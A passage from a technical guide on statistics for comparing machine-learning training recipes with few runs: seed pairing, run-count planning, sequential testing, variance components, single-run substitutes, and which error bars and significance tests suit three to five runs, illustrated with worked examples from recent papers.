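Pairing by seed is more useful when the seed controls sampling from a trained generator. The seed sets the random noise from which each picture or video begins, and no training happens between the seed and the result, so shared noise is more likely to affect both results in the same way. *FlowCred* (2026) applies the covariance formula to a video generator that starts from the same noise for two competing prompts. With M shared seeds, the variance of the average difference falls by 2Cov/M if the covariance is positive.

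### The same ten scores, matched two ways

Suppose another team trains A and B five times each, with seeds 1 to 5, and tests all ten networks on the same 1,000 photographs:

| Seed | A | B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 90.9 | 91.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 0.5 |
| Average | 91.2 | 91.6 | 0.4 |

The variances are 0.245 for A and 0.215 for B, and the covariance is 0.225. The variance of the differences is 0.245 + 0.215 − 2 × 0.225, or 0.01, so their standard deviation is 0.1. The standard error of the average difference is 0.1/√5, or 0.045, and the multiplier for a 95% interval from five differences is 2.78. The paired interval is 0.28 to 0.52, which is well above zero.

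If the team ignores the pairing by seed, the standard error is the square root of (0.245 + 0.215)/5, or 0.30. The multiplier is 2.31, and the interval is −0.30 to 1.10. This interval includes zero, so the team can't tell from the same ten scores whether B is better.

Now suppose B's five runs had produced the same scores for different seeds:

| Seed | A | B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2 | 91.1 | −0.1 |
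| 2 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 91.9 | 91.6 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 90.9 | 91.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 91.4 | 92.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 91.2 | 91.6 | 0.4 |

The averages and the unpaired interval are the same as before, but the correlation has fallen from 0.98 to about 0.07. The paired interval is −0.41 to 1.21, slightly wider than the unpaired one, because pairing reduced the standard error only from 0.30 to 0.29 but raised the multiplier from 2.31 to 2.78. The multiplier is larger when there are fewer degrees of freedom, which are the independent pieces of information about the spread. Five differences leave four degrees of freedom, while two separate groups of five leave eight.

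The correlation therefore has to be large enough to pay for the lost degrees of freedom. If A's and B's scores have the same standard deviation, the paired interval is narrower only above these correlations:

| Runs per recipe | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.06 |

With the correlation of 0.36 between rankings in Dufour and colleagues' grid, pairing would make the interval only about 4% narrower with five runs per network, and about 14% narrower with ten.

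Bouthillier and colleagues are more favourable to pairing. They say that pairing the initial weights of different architectures wouldn't help much but wouldn't hurt, and that a researcher in doubt should pair. That advice is right for the measure they recommend, the share of matched runs in which one recipe beats the other. They match runs at random when there is no natural match, so the number of pairs is the same either way and pairing loses no information. Pairing does lose some information in an interval for the average difference.

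### Choosing before seeing the results

The two versions of the example show why the team has to choose its analysis in advance. If it calculates both intervals and reports whichever excludes zero, its false alarm rate can rise from 5% to as much as 10%. The matching can also mislead, because a spreadsheet error can make unrelated runs look paired. In the first version, each A run has the same rank among A's runs as the B run with the same seed has among B's. Sorting each column separately would produce the same table from unrelated runs. Only eight of the 120 ways to match these A and B scores give a paired interval that excludes zero.

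A small pilot can't settle whether seeds have a shared effect on the paired runs. Even if they have none, the correlation across five pairs will exceed 0.31 about three times in ten.

A workable rule is to always pair by test case and data split, and to pair by seed only when earlier runs support it. If each run has its own split, the team should give A and B the same splits and analyse the differences, because the split very likely affects both. If all the runs share one split and only the seeds change, the team should use different seeds for A and B so that their runs are independent, and analyse them as independent. The exception is when many earlier runs of similar recipes have shown a correlation clearly above the break-even value for the planned number of runs, as Sharma's 22 seeds did for his simulator. The team should record the choice in the plan along with the number of runs, and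 keep to it even if the other analysis would give a narrower interval.

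## How many runs to make, and what to do when one is all you can afford

The number of runs needed depends on how much scores vary from run to run, how small a gap the team wants to find, and how often it is willing to be wrong. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap and a 20% chance of missing a gap when there is one. The chance of finding a real gap is called *power*, so the usual target is 80% power.

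### The planning formula

Suppose A and B have the same standard deviation and the team trains k runs of each with different seeds. The standard error of the gap between the two averages is the standard deviation times √(2/k). The gap counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured gap would fall short of the line half the time. To clear the line 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for k gives

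runs per recipe ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation/gap)²

In a paired comparison, the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs, so the formula becomes

pairs ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences/gap)²

If pairing achieves nothing, the differences have a standard deviation √2 times that of single runs, and the two formulas give the same answer.

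If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, the team needs about 16 runs of each recipe to detect a gap of 0.5 points and 63 to detect a gap of 0.25, since halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more runs.

Both formulas treat the standard deviation as known, but the team estimates it from the same runs, so the multiplier comes from Student's t distribution and is larger than 1.96. A simple correction is to add one run per recipe, or two pairs in a paired comparison. The 16 and 63 runs become 17 and 64, and a paired comparison in which the gap equals the standard deviation of the differences needs 10 pairs instead of 8. Below about five runs, even the corrected number can be one too low.

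The same calculation in reverse gives the *noise floor* of a design, the smallest gap that it can reliably tell from run-to-run noise. For a standard deviation of 0.5 points and 80% power:

| Runs per recipe | Noise floor (points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 64 | 0.25 |

With three runs of each recipe, a gap has to be about three standard deviations wide to be found. The team with 500 photographs measured a standard deviation of 0.55 points, so it needs 6 runs per recipe to find a one-point gap and about 120 to find a gap of 0.2 points. Any gap it finds applies only to those 500 photographs.

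### A few runs measure the noise poorly

The formula needs a standard deviation, and a handful of runs gives only a vague one. If scores follow a bell curve, the chi-squared distribution gives the range that contains the true value 95% of the time:

| Runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Runs per recipe needed if the gap equals the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4 to 620 |
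| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 6 to 130 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 7 to 52 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 9 to 33 |

The ranges are lopsided because three runs can easily land close together by luck, but seldom land much further apart than usual. The number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so the error is larger in the last column. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated from three runs that each recipe needs about 11, but those three runs are compatible with needing anywhere from 3 to more than 400.

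A pilot of a few runs is still useful. It shows how long a run takes, whether some runs fail, and roughly how noisy the scores are. To be safe, the team can plan with a larger standard deviation than the one it measured. In 80% of five-run pilots, the true standard deviation is less than 1.56 times the estimate. Planning with 1.56 times the estimate raises the number of runs needed to detect a half-point gap from 17 to about 40.

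Pooling variance estimates from earlier work often takes less compute than making more runs. If the team has five runs of each of four similar recipes, it can average the four variances, which narrows the range for the true standard deviation to between 0.74 and 1.5 times the estimate. The recipes have to be similar in more than average accuracy, since Jordan's two recipes with the same average accuracy differed 3.5-fold in variance.

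The gap in the formula should be the smallest improvement that would change the team's decision, such as whether to adopt B, rather than the gap measured in a pilot. With three runs of each recipe and a standard deviation of 0.5, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.41 points, so a pilot gap of 0.8 could easily come from a true gap of 0.3. A team that planned for 0.8 would then make far too few runs.

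### Adding runs until the result is significant

Suppose the team trains five runs of each recipe and gets a p-value of 0.09. It then trains five more of each and tests again, planning to stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. More data is usually better, but this stopping rule gives a recipe with no advantage several chances to look better by luck.

If there is no true gap and the team tests after every equal-sized batch, the false-alarm rate is about 8% with two tests, 11% with three, 14% with five and 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of batches, a false alarm is eventually certain. The measured gap is also too large on average, because the team stops when the gap happens to be high.

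The simplest valid alternative is to fix the number of runs and test once. A team that wants to be able to stop early can schedule several tests in advance and make each one stricter. Under a rule that Pocock devised for clinical trials, two equally spaced tests at the 2.9% level have a combined false-alarm rate of 5%, and three tests need the 2.2% level to keep the same rate. With a half-point gap and a standard deviation of 0.5, the team could test after 10 runs per recipe and again after 20. It would stop at 10 nearly half the time and use about 15 runs per recipe on average, compared with 17 in the fixed design. The saving is small here, but it grows if the gap is larger than the team assumed.

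The first batch can also set the final number of runs, if the plan says to use only its spread for this. The team calculates the standard deviation within each recipe without comparing the averages, puts it into the formula, and trains the remaining runs. The final comparison includes the first batch. If that batch is very small, this method raises the false-alarm rate somewhat above 5%, but by far less than repeated testing does.

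### More runs or more test cases?

More runs and more test cases shrink different parts of a comparison's variance, so a budget should go to whichever part is largest. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these parts in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of small simulated rooms where an agent that sees only the patch of floor in front of it has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained an LSTM, which has memory, and an MLP, which does not, on the same 30 seeds and tested both on 64 maps. The agents choose their moves partly at random, so Reveron-Fonseca replayed every trained network three more times to measure the variance from those choices separately.

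The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and the MLP in 58.9%. For the MLP, the variance of a single pass-or-fail episode had these parts:

- Seed, 0.0032. Some training runs produce better agents.
- Map, 0.0911. Some maps are harder for every agent.
- Seed and map together, 0.0184. One run finds a map easy that another finds hard.
- Random moves, 0.1313. The same network on the same map succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next.

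Averaging divides the seed part by the number of runs and the map part by the number of maps. It divides the combined part by runs times maps, and the random-move part by the total number of episodes. The standard error of the MLP's average score, in percentage points, is then:

| Design | On these maps | On new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs, 64 maps | 2.35 | 4.45 |
| 10 runs, 64 maps, each played three times | 2.04 | 4.29 |
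| 30 runs, 64 maps | 1.36 | 4.01 |
| 10 runs, 256 maps | 1.95 | 2.71 |
| 30 runs, 256 maps | 1.12 | 2.20 |

Tripling the runs is the best way to make the score on a fixed set of maps more precise, but it barely helps support a claim about new maps. Quadrupling the maps supports such a claim much better.

Cost matters too. If maps are free, the best number of test episodes per run is

√[(variance per episode within a run/seed variance) × (cost of training/cost of one episode)]

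The variance within a run is 0.0184 + 0.1313 = 0.1497, about 47 times the seed variance. Training an MLP took 4.7 minutes, and replaying its checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) for about 2,200 episodes took about a minute. The formula gives roughly 700 episodes per run, while the study's main score used 64. Playing 700 would add about 20 seconds per run and reduce the number of runs needed by almost two fifths.

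Reveron-Fonseca calculated that a study comparing the two agents would need 3 seeds to detect a true gap of 20 points, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. These figures come from the paired formula without the small-sample correction, which raises them to about 5, 13 and 45. The correction matters most when there are few seeds. With 3 seeds, a paired t-test would detect a true 20-point gap only about 40% of the time.

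Pairing by seed seems to have barely reduced the noise in this study. The scores had a standard deviation of 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP. If the two models' scores were unrelated, their difference would have a standard deviation of 11.9 points, and the seed counts above imply about 11.6. The advantage of pairing came from the shared maps.

Estimating the average gap to within ±5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only the 64 test maps, but 178 if it covers maps in general. Based on those figures, doubling the number of test maps would cut the 178 seeds to about 33.

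The number of runs needed also depends on the score. The study also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, a yes-or-no verdict based on two consecutive test scores during training. About 76% of the variation in this verdict between runs came from chance in the test episodes, and replaying the saved networks changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 seeds. Replaying every checkpoint three times would halve that number by reducing the test noise.

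Final success separated the two agents with fewer seeds than the area under the learning curve did. The gap between the agents was 25.1 points on final success, or about 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 5.8 points on the area, or about 1.1 standard deviations. The area looks far better when scores are compared by the seeds needed to detect the same number of points, since it needs only 9 to detect a gap of 5 points. Comparing the gaps in standard deviations is better because it accounts for how much the agents differ on each score.

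In image classification, a bigger test set means collecting and labelling more photographs. In the earlier two-class example, where a few cases favour each recipe, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.55 points with five runs per recipe on 1,000 photographs, the same as with 20 runs per recipe on 500. A team that has five runs per recipe on 500 photographs can therefore get the same reduction in noise by labelling 500 more photographs or by training 30 more networks.

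Adding runs cannot show why a gap exists. In the second part of the study, Reveron-Fonseca gave the step count to a memory-free network the size of the LSTM, and it came within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps. Most of the apparent advantage of memory came from having the step count. Reveron-Fonseca added one supporting comparison, a wide MLP without the step count, only after looking at 46 of the 80 planned runs, so the paper labels it exploratory and gives it no verdict.

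### When one full run is the limit

Training a large language model from scratch can take hundreds or thousands of GPU hours, which often rules out repeating every run. Researchers have found several partial substitutes:

| Substitute | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Several seeds of a small model | All the run-to-run noise at that size | Whether the noise and the gap are the same at full size |
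| Several seeds of one key configuration | All the run-to-run noise at full size | Every other configuration |
| Repeating only the last part of training | Noise from the last part | Initial weights and everything else before the branch |
| Spread among the late checkpoints of one run | How much a score jumps from one checkpoint to the next | Lasting differences between runs |

### Several seeds of a small model

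*ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to clean web pages for training other models. To compare this method with seven other ways of preparing the text, the researchers trained models with 400 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion weights. One training run took 26 GPU hours at the smallest size and 740 at the largest, so each main result comes from a single run. The score is an average over 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

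Yu and colleagues measured seed-to-seed noise only in models with 400 million weights. They trained five seeds on their own text and five on text from a rival method, UltraX. Runs on their text averaged 0.1539 with a standard deviation of 0.0039, and runs on UltraX's text averaged 0.1416 with a standard deviation of 0.0036. The worst run on their text beat the best run on UltraX's, so seed luck doesn't explain the lead at this size.

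But at 400 million weights, FineWeb, a set of hand-written filters, was a stronger rival than UltraX. It scored 0.1465 in its single run, and ReScraper scored 0.1535 in its single run in the same table. That gap of 0.0069 is only about 1.3 times the standard deviation of a difference between two single runs. By the planning formula, six runs of each would be enough to detect a gap of this size. Six FineWeb runs would take 156 GPU hours, about 1% of the 14,643 the project used.

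At the larger sizes, ReScraper led its best rival by about 0.012. If the noise there is the same as at 400 million weights, this lead is a little over two standard deviations of the difference between single runs. This supports the modest claim that the lead is larger than the noise seen in a small model. The 1.4-billion result needs extra caution because the researchers also used the score at that size to choose their final version. The same noise estimate also weakens some smaller findings. For example, removing the editing step lowered the score at 1.4 billion weights by 0.0065, a difference that could easily arise by chance between two single runs.

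Noise at full size could be larger or smaller, and the ranking of the methods can also change with size. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used models trained on 25 different text collections to check how often a ranking at 60 million weights matches the ranking at about a billion. The two sizes ranked a pair of collections the same way 94.5% of the time on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but only 60.8% of the time on SQuAD, which asks for answers found in a passage. Guessing would give 50%. Both rankings were based on how much probability a model gave to the right answer. On most benchmarks, that measure carried over from small models to large ones better than accuracy did, so using it can make a small experiment more informative with little extra computation.

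*Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) divides a language model's internal vector into N equal parts. N = 1 was the best of seven values in a model with 5.5 million weights, but at 123 million weights, N = 1 and N = 3 could not be told apart with three seeds. Three seeds would usually miss any gap smaller than about three standard deviations, so this is weak evidence that the two are equal. But it does show that the small model's result was not enough to choose between them.

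### Several seeds of the key configuration

A team with a large grid of experiments can repeat the most important one. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested a short warm-up in which a language model trains on artificial sequences of brackets before it sees real text. They covered several model sizes and four mixtures of training text, mostly with one run each. They then added two more seeds, each with and without the warm-up, for a model with 3 billion weights on a mixture called Marin. An ordinary run took about 1,136 GPU hours, and the four extra runs took roughly 4,700 in total.

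The warm-up raised the average over ten benchmarks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for the three seeds, while the baseline's score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5. Yamaguchi and colleagues had picked this configuration partly because it showed the largest gain at that size, so luck might have inflated the first seed's gain. The two new seeds played no part in that choice, and their similar gains show that luck didn't inflate the first.

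Repeating the runs also exposed results that did not hold up. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the warm-up's effect was −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points, so the one-run result is weak evidence even of whether the warm-up helps or hurts.

The researchers can therefore claim a gain of about 1.8 points for this size and mixture and rule out seed luck as the explanation, but the claim does not cover the other configurations. On another mixture, OLMo3, the gain at 3 billion weights was about zero, and it varied more than twice as much between checkpoints as the gain on Marin did. Assuming that OLMo3 has the same small seed spread as Marin would probably make the OLMo3 result look more certain than it is.

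### Repeating the last part of training

Branching means copying a partly trained network and finishing its training several times. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model learns faster if each training document starts with its web address. Their main model had 1.6 billion weights and took 1,536 GPU hours to train. To estimate the noise, they finished training the baseline three times from the 90% point, each time on a separate set of data. The two extra endings used about a fifth of the compute of a full run.

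The three endings averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten tasks, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The new method scored 56.7. Gao and colleagues concluded that the variance of their experiments should be low, but the test can't support that much:

- All three endings share their initial weights and the first 90% of their data, so any luck in those is the same for all of them.
- By the last tenth of training, the learning rate has dropped to about an eighth of its maximum, so the three copies can't move far apart.
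- Three scores leave the standard deviation uncertain. A range of 0.05 to 0.63 fits them.
- They branched only the baseline. The new method ends with a switch to ordinary text without addresses, which might add noise of its own.

The 0.1 points is therefore more a lower limit on the run-to-run noise than an estimate of it. An accurate report would say that the choice of data in the last tenth of training does not explain the one-point gain, and that the effect of the seed is unknown.

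Branching was more informative about single tasks, where the standard deviation reached 0.9 points. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the new method appeared to lose a point, scoring 63.8 to the baseline's 64.8. The baseline's other two endings scored 63.1 and 63.4, which lowers its average to 63.8 and removes the loss. The 5.2-point gain on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, remained because all three endings scored within 0.2 points of 46.0. A gap between two methods is not evidence of a real difference if the last tenth of training alone can move a score by as much.

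### The spread among late checkpoints

Scoring the last few checkpoints of a single run takes the least compute of any substitute for more runs. Most teams already save checkpoints, so it needs no extra training, and it shows how much the result depends on exactly when training stopped. Heineman and colleagues found that the accuracy of one model with a billion weights on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints.

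Benchmarks with a large spread among late checkpoints also had a large spread among runs, both across ten such models trained from different initial weights and across ten trained with different data orders. The late-checkpoint spread accounted for 82% of the variation between benchmarks in noise from initial weights and 86% in noise from data order, so it is a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy.

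The spread across checkpoints can correlate with the spread across seeds and still differ from it in size. If seed noise were three times the checkpoint noise on every benchmark, the correlation would be perfect, but a team that used checkpoint noise as its estimate would underestimate seed noise by a factor of three. A team needs at least a few repeated runs, perhaps at a small scale, to find the ratio. Neighbouring checkpoints also share most of their training, so any luck early in the run affects them all.

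The Marin experiment shows how this can mislead. Yamaguchi and colleagues called a gain stable if its average over six late checkpoints was larger than its standard deviation across them. One of their tests measures how well a model repeats a list of nouns from earlier in a text, with lower scores better. With the first seed, the warm-up changed the score by −0.073, about three times the standard deviation of 0.024, so the gain counted as stable. With the second seed, the change was +0.014, so the gain disappeared even though it had varied little across the first run's checkpoints.

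The number of checkpoints matters less than this. Heineman and colleagues recommend at least nine, but they only require the estimate to be below twice the true standard deviation at least 95% of the time, and two checkpoints already meet that requirement. Even with nine independent scores, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.9 times the estimate.

Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints removes much of the jumpiness in a single run's result and takes almost no extra compute, as long as the team fixes the number of checkpoints in advance. In the pre-pretraining study, the warm-up's effect on BLiMP changed sign in 6 of 12 configurations when the researchers averaged the last six checkpoints instead of using only the final one. For one model, the warm-up raised the score by 2.9 points at the final checkpoint but lowered it by 0.3 points on the six-checkpoint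 average. With one run of each recipe, a team can then claim that one trained network beats the other by more than the jumps between checkpoints, but not yet that its recipe is better.

### Many different single runs

Running a comparison once in each of several settings gives some protection from luck. Gao and colleagues tested web addresses at four model sizes on one text collection, and at one size on two others, and the method won all six times. If it made no difference, that would happen one time in 64. The bracket warm-up raised the average score in 11 of 12 combinations of size and mixture, which would happen by luck alone about three times in a thousand.

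These odds assume that the comparisons are independent. They are not quite independent, because they all use the same test questions, and a quirk in those questions that favours one method can count every time. The odds also apply only to the direction of the effect, not its size. A team that can run each recipe six times could use six settings to support a claim that B usually helps, or six seeds in one setting to find out how much B helps there.

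## Error bars and significance tests for a handful of runs

The planned runs produce a short list of scores for each recipe. Papers usually show the average for each recipe with error bars, and readers judge the gap by eye. To do that, they need to know what the bars measure, and even then, whether the bars overlap is a poor guide to whether the difference is real.

### What each kind of bar measures

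Recipe A's five runs on 500 photographs averaged 90.0%, and its first network got 450 photographs right. The team could draw any of four bars:

| Bar | Half-width (points) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.55 | How far from the average does a single run typically land? |
| Standard error | 0.24 | How far is this five-run average likely to be from the recipe's average on these photographs? |
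| 95% confidence interval | 0.68 | Which averages for the recipe, on these photographs, fit the five scores? |
| 95% bootstrap over test cases, first network only | 2.6 | Which true accuracies for this one network fit its 500 answers? |

The bootstrap in the last row resamples the network's 500 answers a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting accuracies as the interval. This involves no retraining, so the interval leaves out differences between training runs. It is also much too wide for judging the gap between A and B, because most of the variation it does include cancels when the team compares both networks on the same photographs.

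### An interval for the gap

A claim that B beats A needs an interval for the gap itself. Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, published enough individual scores to build one. Their method, TG-IES, saves computation by skipping the gradient calculation for images whose loss has settled. In one of their settings, an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

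| Seed | Ordinary training | TG-IES | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.98 | 92.33 | −0.65 |
| 1 | 92.88 | 92.49 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 92.86 | 92.51 | −0.35 |

The paired interval takes five steps:

1. Average the differences: −0.46.
2. Calculate their standard deviation, dividing by one less than their number: 0.163.
3. Divide by √3 to get the standard error: 0.094.
4. Look up the t multiplier for two degrees of freedom: 4.30.
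5. Multiply and add to both sides: −0.46 ± 0.40, or −0.87 to −0.06.

The interval excludes zero, so the shortcut seems to cost some accuracy here.

If the team treats the seeds as unrelated, it uses Welch's t-test, which allows the two recipes to have different spreads. The standard error is the square root of (0.0041 + 0.0097)/3, where the two numbers are the variances of the two recipes. That gives 0.068. For k runs of each recipe with standard deviations s_A and s_B,

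degrees of freedom = (k − 1)(s_A² + s_B²)²/(s_A⁴ + s_B⁴)

The Welch degrees of freedom equal 2(k − 1) when the spreads match and fall towards k − 1 when one is much larger. Here they are 3.4, so the t multiplier is about 2.96 and the interval is −0.66 to −0.26.

The unpaired interval is narrower because the seed that was best for ordinary training was worst for TG-IES. Three pairs often show a strong correlation by chance. If the scores are unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation is above 0.9 or below −0.9 in 29% of cases. In the eight settings that Shoeb and colleagues repeated with three seeds, pairing reduced the standard deviation of the difference in three, increased it in four and left it unchanged in one. Unrelated scores would produce a split like this, although the paired runs shared their initial weights and batch order.

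### Why overlapping bars prove little

Suppose B's five runs average 91.0 with the same standard deviation as A's. The 95% intervals, 89.3 to 90.7 for A and 90.3 to 91.7 for B, overlap. But the gap of 1.0 has a standard error of √(0.24² + 0.24²), or 0.35, which gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.8 and a p-value of 0.02. Checking whether the two bars overlap amounts to adding their uncertainties, which overstates the uncertainty in the gap, because it is unlikely that A's average is far too high and B's far too low in the same experiment.

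The next table gives the p-value from a t-test when two equally long bars just touch:

| Type of bar | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation | 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.0003 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Clear space between standard-error bars is therefore weak evidence of a difference, and a small overlap between 95% intervals is compatible with strong evidence.

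### Four tests on the same six scores

The choice of test matters a great deal when there are only three runs. These are the two-sided p-values for the six TG-IES scores above:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Welch's t | 0.004 |
| Paired t | 0.04 |
| Permutation, seeds unrelated | 0.10 |
| Permutation, paired by seed | 0.25 |

A permutation test shuffles the labels. If the two methods were equivalent, any three of the six scores could equally well have belonged to TG-IES. There are 20 ways to choose three, and only the actual choice and its mirror image separate the groups completely, so the p-value is 2/20. In the paired version the labels can swap only within a seed. That gives eight arrangements, two of which put all the differences on the same side, and a p-value of 2/8. No set of scores, however far apart, can give a smaller p-value than these:

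| Runs per recipe | Paired permutation | Unpaired permutation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

A two-sided paired permutation test needs at least six pairs of runs to reach the 5% level, and an unpaired one needs at least four runs of each recipe.

The t-tests get below these limits because they also use the size of the gap relative to the scatter, which is only trustworthy if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Bouthillier and colleagues found distributions very close to a bell curve on four of their five tasks. On the fifth, the test set was so small that only a few different scores were possible, but the distribution was still roughly symmetrical. The t-tests are less trustworthy for a recipe that sometimes fails to train, because one collapsed run moves the average and inflates the spread.

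Reinforcement learning scores are more irregular, and the advice there is stricter. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that Welch's test and the bootstrap had false-alarm rates that differed from the intended ones. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) recommends Welch's test with a threshold below 5%, to keep the real false-alarm rate under 5%. It warns that with fewer than five runs, t-tests usually raise too many false alarms and detect only gaps larger than about two standard deviations. It also advises against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs. A permutation test has the right false-alarm rate when the two recipes have identical score distributions, so that warning probably concerns recipes with the same average but different spreads.

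### Why a bootstrap of three runs is too narrow

Some papers bootstrap the runs instead of the test cases. For the three TG-IES differences, this means repeatedly drawing three with replacement and averaging them. One of the 27 equally likely draws picks −0.65 all three times. Its probability is 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. The same applies to −0.35 at the other end, so the interval runs from −0.65 to −0.35, well under half the width of the t interval.

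With three runs, such an interval excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign. If there is no real difference, that happens one time in four. The bootstrap has too few values to draw from, and it makes no allowance for how poorly three values measure the spread, which is what the multiplier of 4.30 is for. For bell-shaped scores, the nominal 95% interval contains the true average about this often:

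| Runs | Actual rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 50 | 94% |

*How Many Random Seeds?* recommends at least 20 runs for the bootstrap, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* recommends at least 50.

### Five runs on 500 cases are not 2,500 results

Five networks tested on 500 photographs give 2,500 right-or-wrong answers. If the team treats them as independent, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points at a 10% error rate. But a photograph that is hard for one network is usually hard for the other four. In the earlier two-class example, the variance per case was 0.09, of which 0.05 came from differences between runs and 0.04 from differences in how hard the cases are. Five runs average out only the 0.05, so the variance of the average score on new cases is

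0.05/2,500 + 0.04/500 = 0.0001

The standard error is 1.0 point, and the 2,500 answers from five runs on the 500 cases give about as much information as 900 independent answers. Even unlimited runs on those cases would give no more information than 1,125 independent answers.

Pooling answers across runs understates the noise more when the networks differ in true accuracy. Jordan's runs of the larger BERT had a standard deviation of 2.24 points on 1,725 test pairs, so the gap between two five-run averages would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Treating the 8,625 answers per recipe as independent, with a 10% error rate, gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. In a test using the smaller figure, two identical recipes would differ significantly about half the time.

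The remedy is to reduce each run to one score and compare A's five scores with B's five. That is enough for claims about the fixed test set, but a claim about new cases also requires a standard error across cases. To calculate it, the team subtracts the share of A's runs that got each photograph right from the share of B's runs that did, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √500. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors across runs and across cases. It tends to be too large, because both contain the run-by-case variance. In the earlier example with five runs of each recipe, it is 1.0 point, while the true figure is 0.77.

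### Three rules for three seeds

In a 2026 paper, Shoeb and colleagues compared methods over three seeds using a paired t interval and a sign test, which counts how many differences favour each method. With three seeds, the sign test's p-value can only be 0.25 or 1, so it cannot separate a large, steady effect from luck. In their main setting, TG-IES skipped 4.6 percentage points more of the gradient calculations than the closest rival version, with an interval of 4.0 to 5.2. Its accuracy differed from that of ordinary training by −0.18 points, with an interval of −0.59 to 0.23. The sign test's p-value is 0.25 for both differences. The researchers note the sign test's limit and call none of their results statistically significant. The evidence comes from the t intervals, which are enough to rule out seed luck as the reason for the computing gain.

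Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, called a difference significant only if it was more than twice the pooled standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of the two variances. They trained networks to compress the outlines of inkjet droplets into a few numbers. With three runs of each recipe, a gap of exactly twice the pooled standard deviation gives

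t = 2/√(2/3) = 2.45

and a p-value of 0.07, so the rule is slightly looser than the usual 5% test. It is good enough for large effects. One added training term raised a clustering score from 0.063 to 0.781, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and that gap is 13 pooled standard deviations.

Because the threshold stays the same however many runs there are, adding runs makes the rule less able to find a moderate improvement. If the true gap is one standard deviation, it will pass the rule about one time in five with three runs per recipe, but almost never with 20. A t-test with 20 runs per recipe would find that gap nearly nine times in ten.

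The formula for the pooled standard deviation also matters. Hashemi and colleagues compared networks that compress each outline into two numbers and into five, with interpolation errors of 0.120 ± 0.001 and 0.136 ± 0.010. They report a gap of 1.6 pooled standard deviations, which matches using the square root of the sum of the variances. The usual formula uses the square root of the average variance and gives about 2.3, which would pass the paper's rule. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.11, because nearly all the scatter comes from one group and the test has barely two degrees of freedom.

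*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) used one-sided Welch tests to compare four language model designs, each trained with three seeds at 131 million weights. The proposed design predicts the next word in one stream of computation and stores information for later words in another. Its validation loss was lower than a standard model's by 0.0495 (p = 0.0004) and lower than those of two control designs by 0.0153 (p = 0.0017) and 0.0161 (p = 0.0022).

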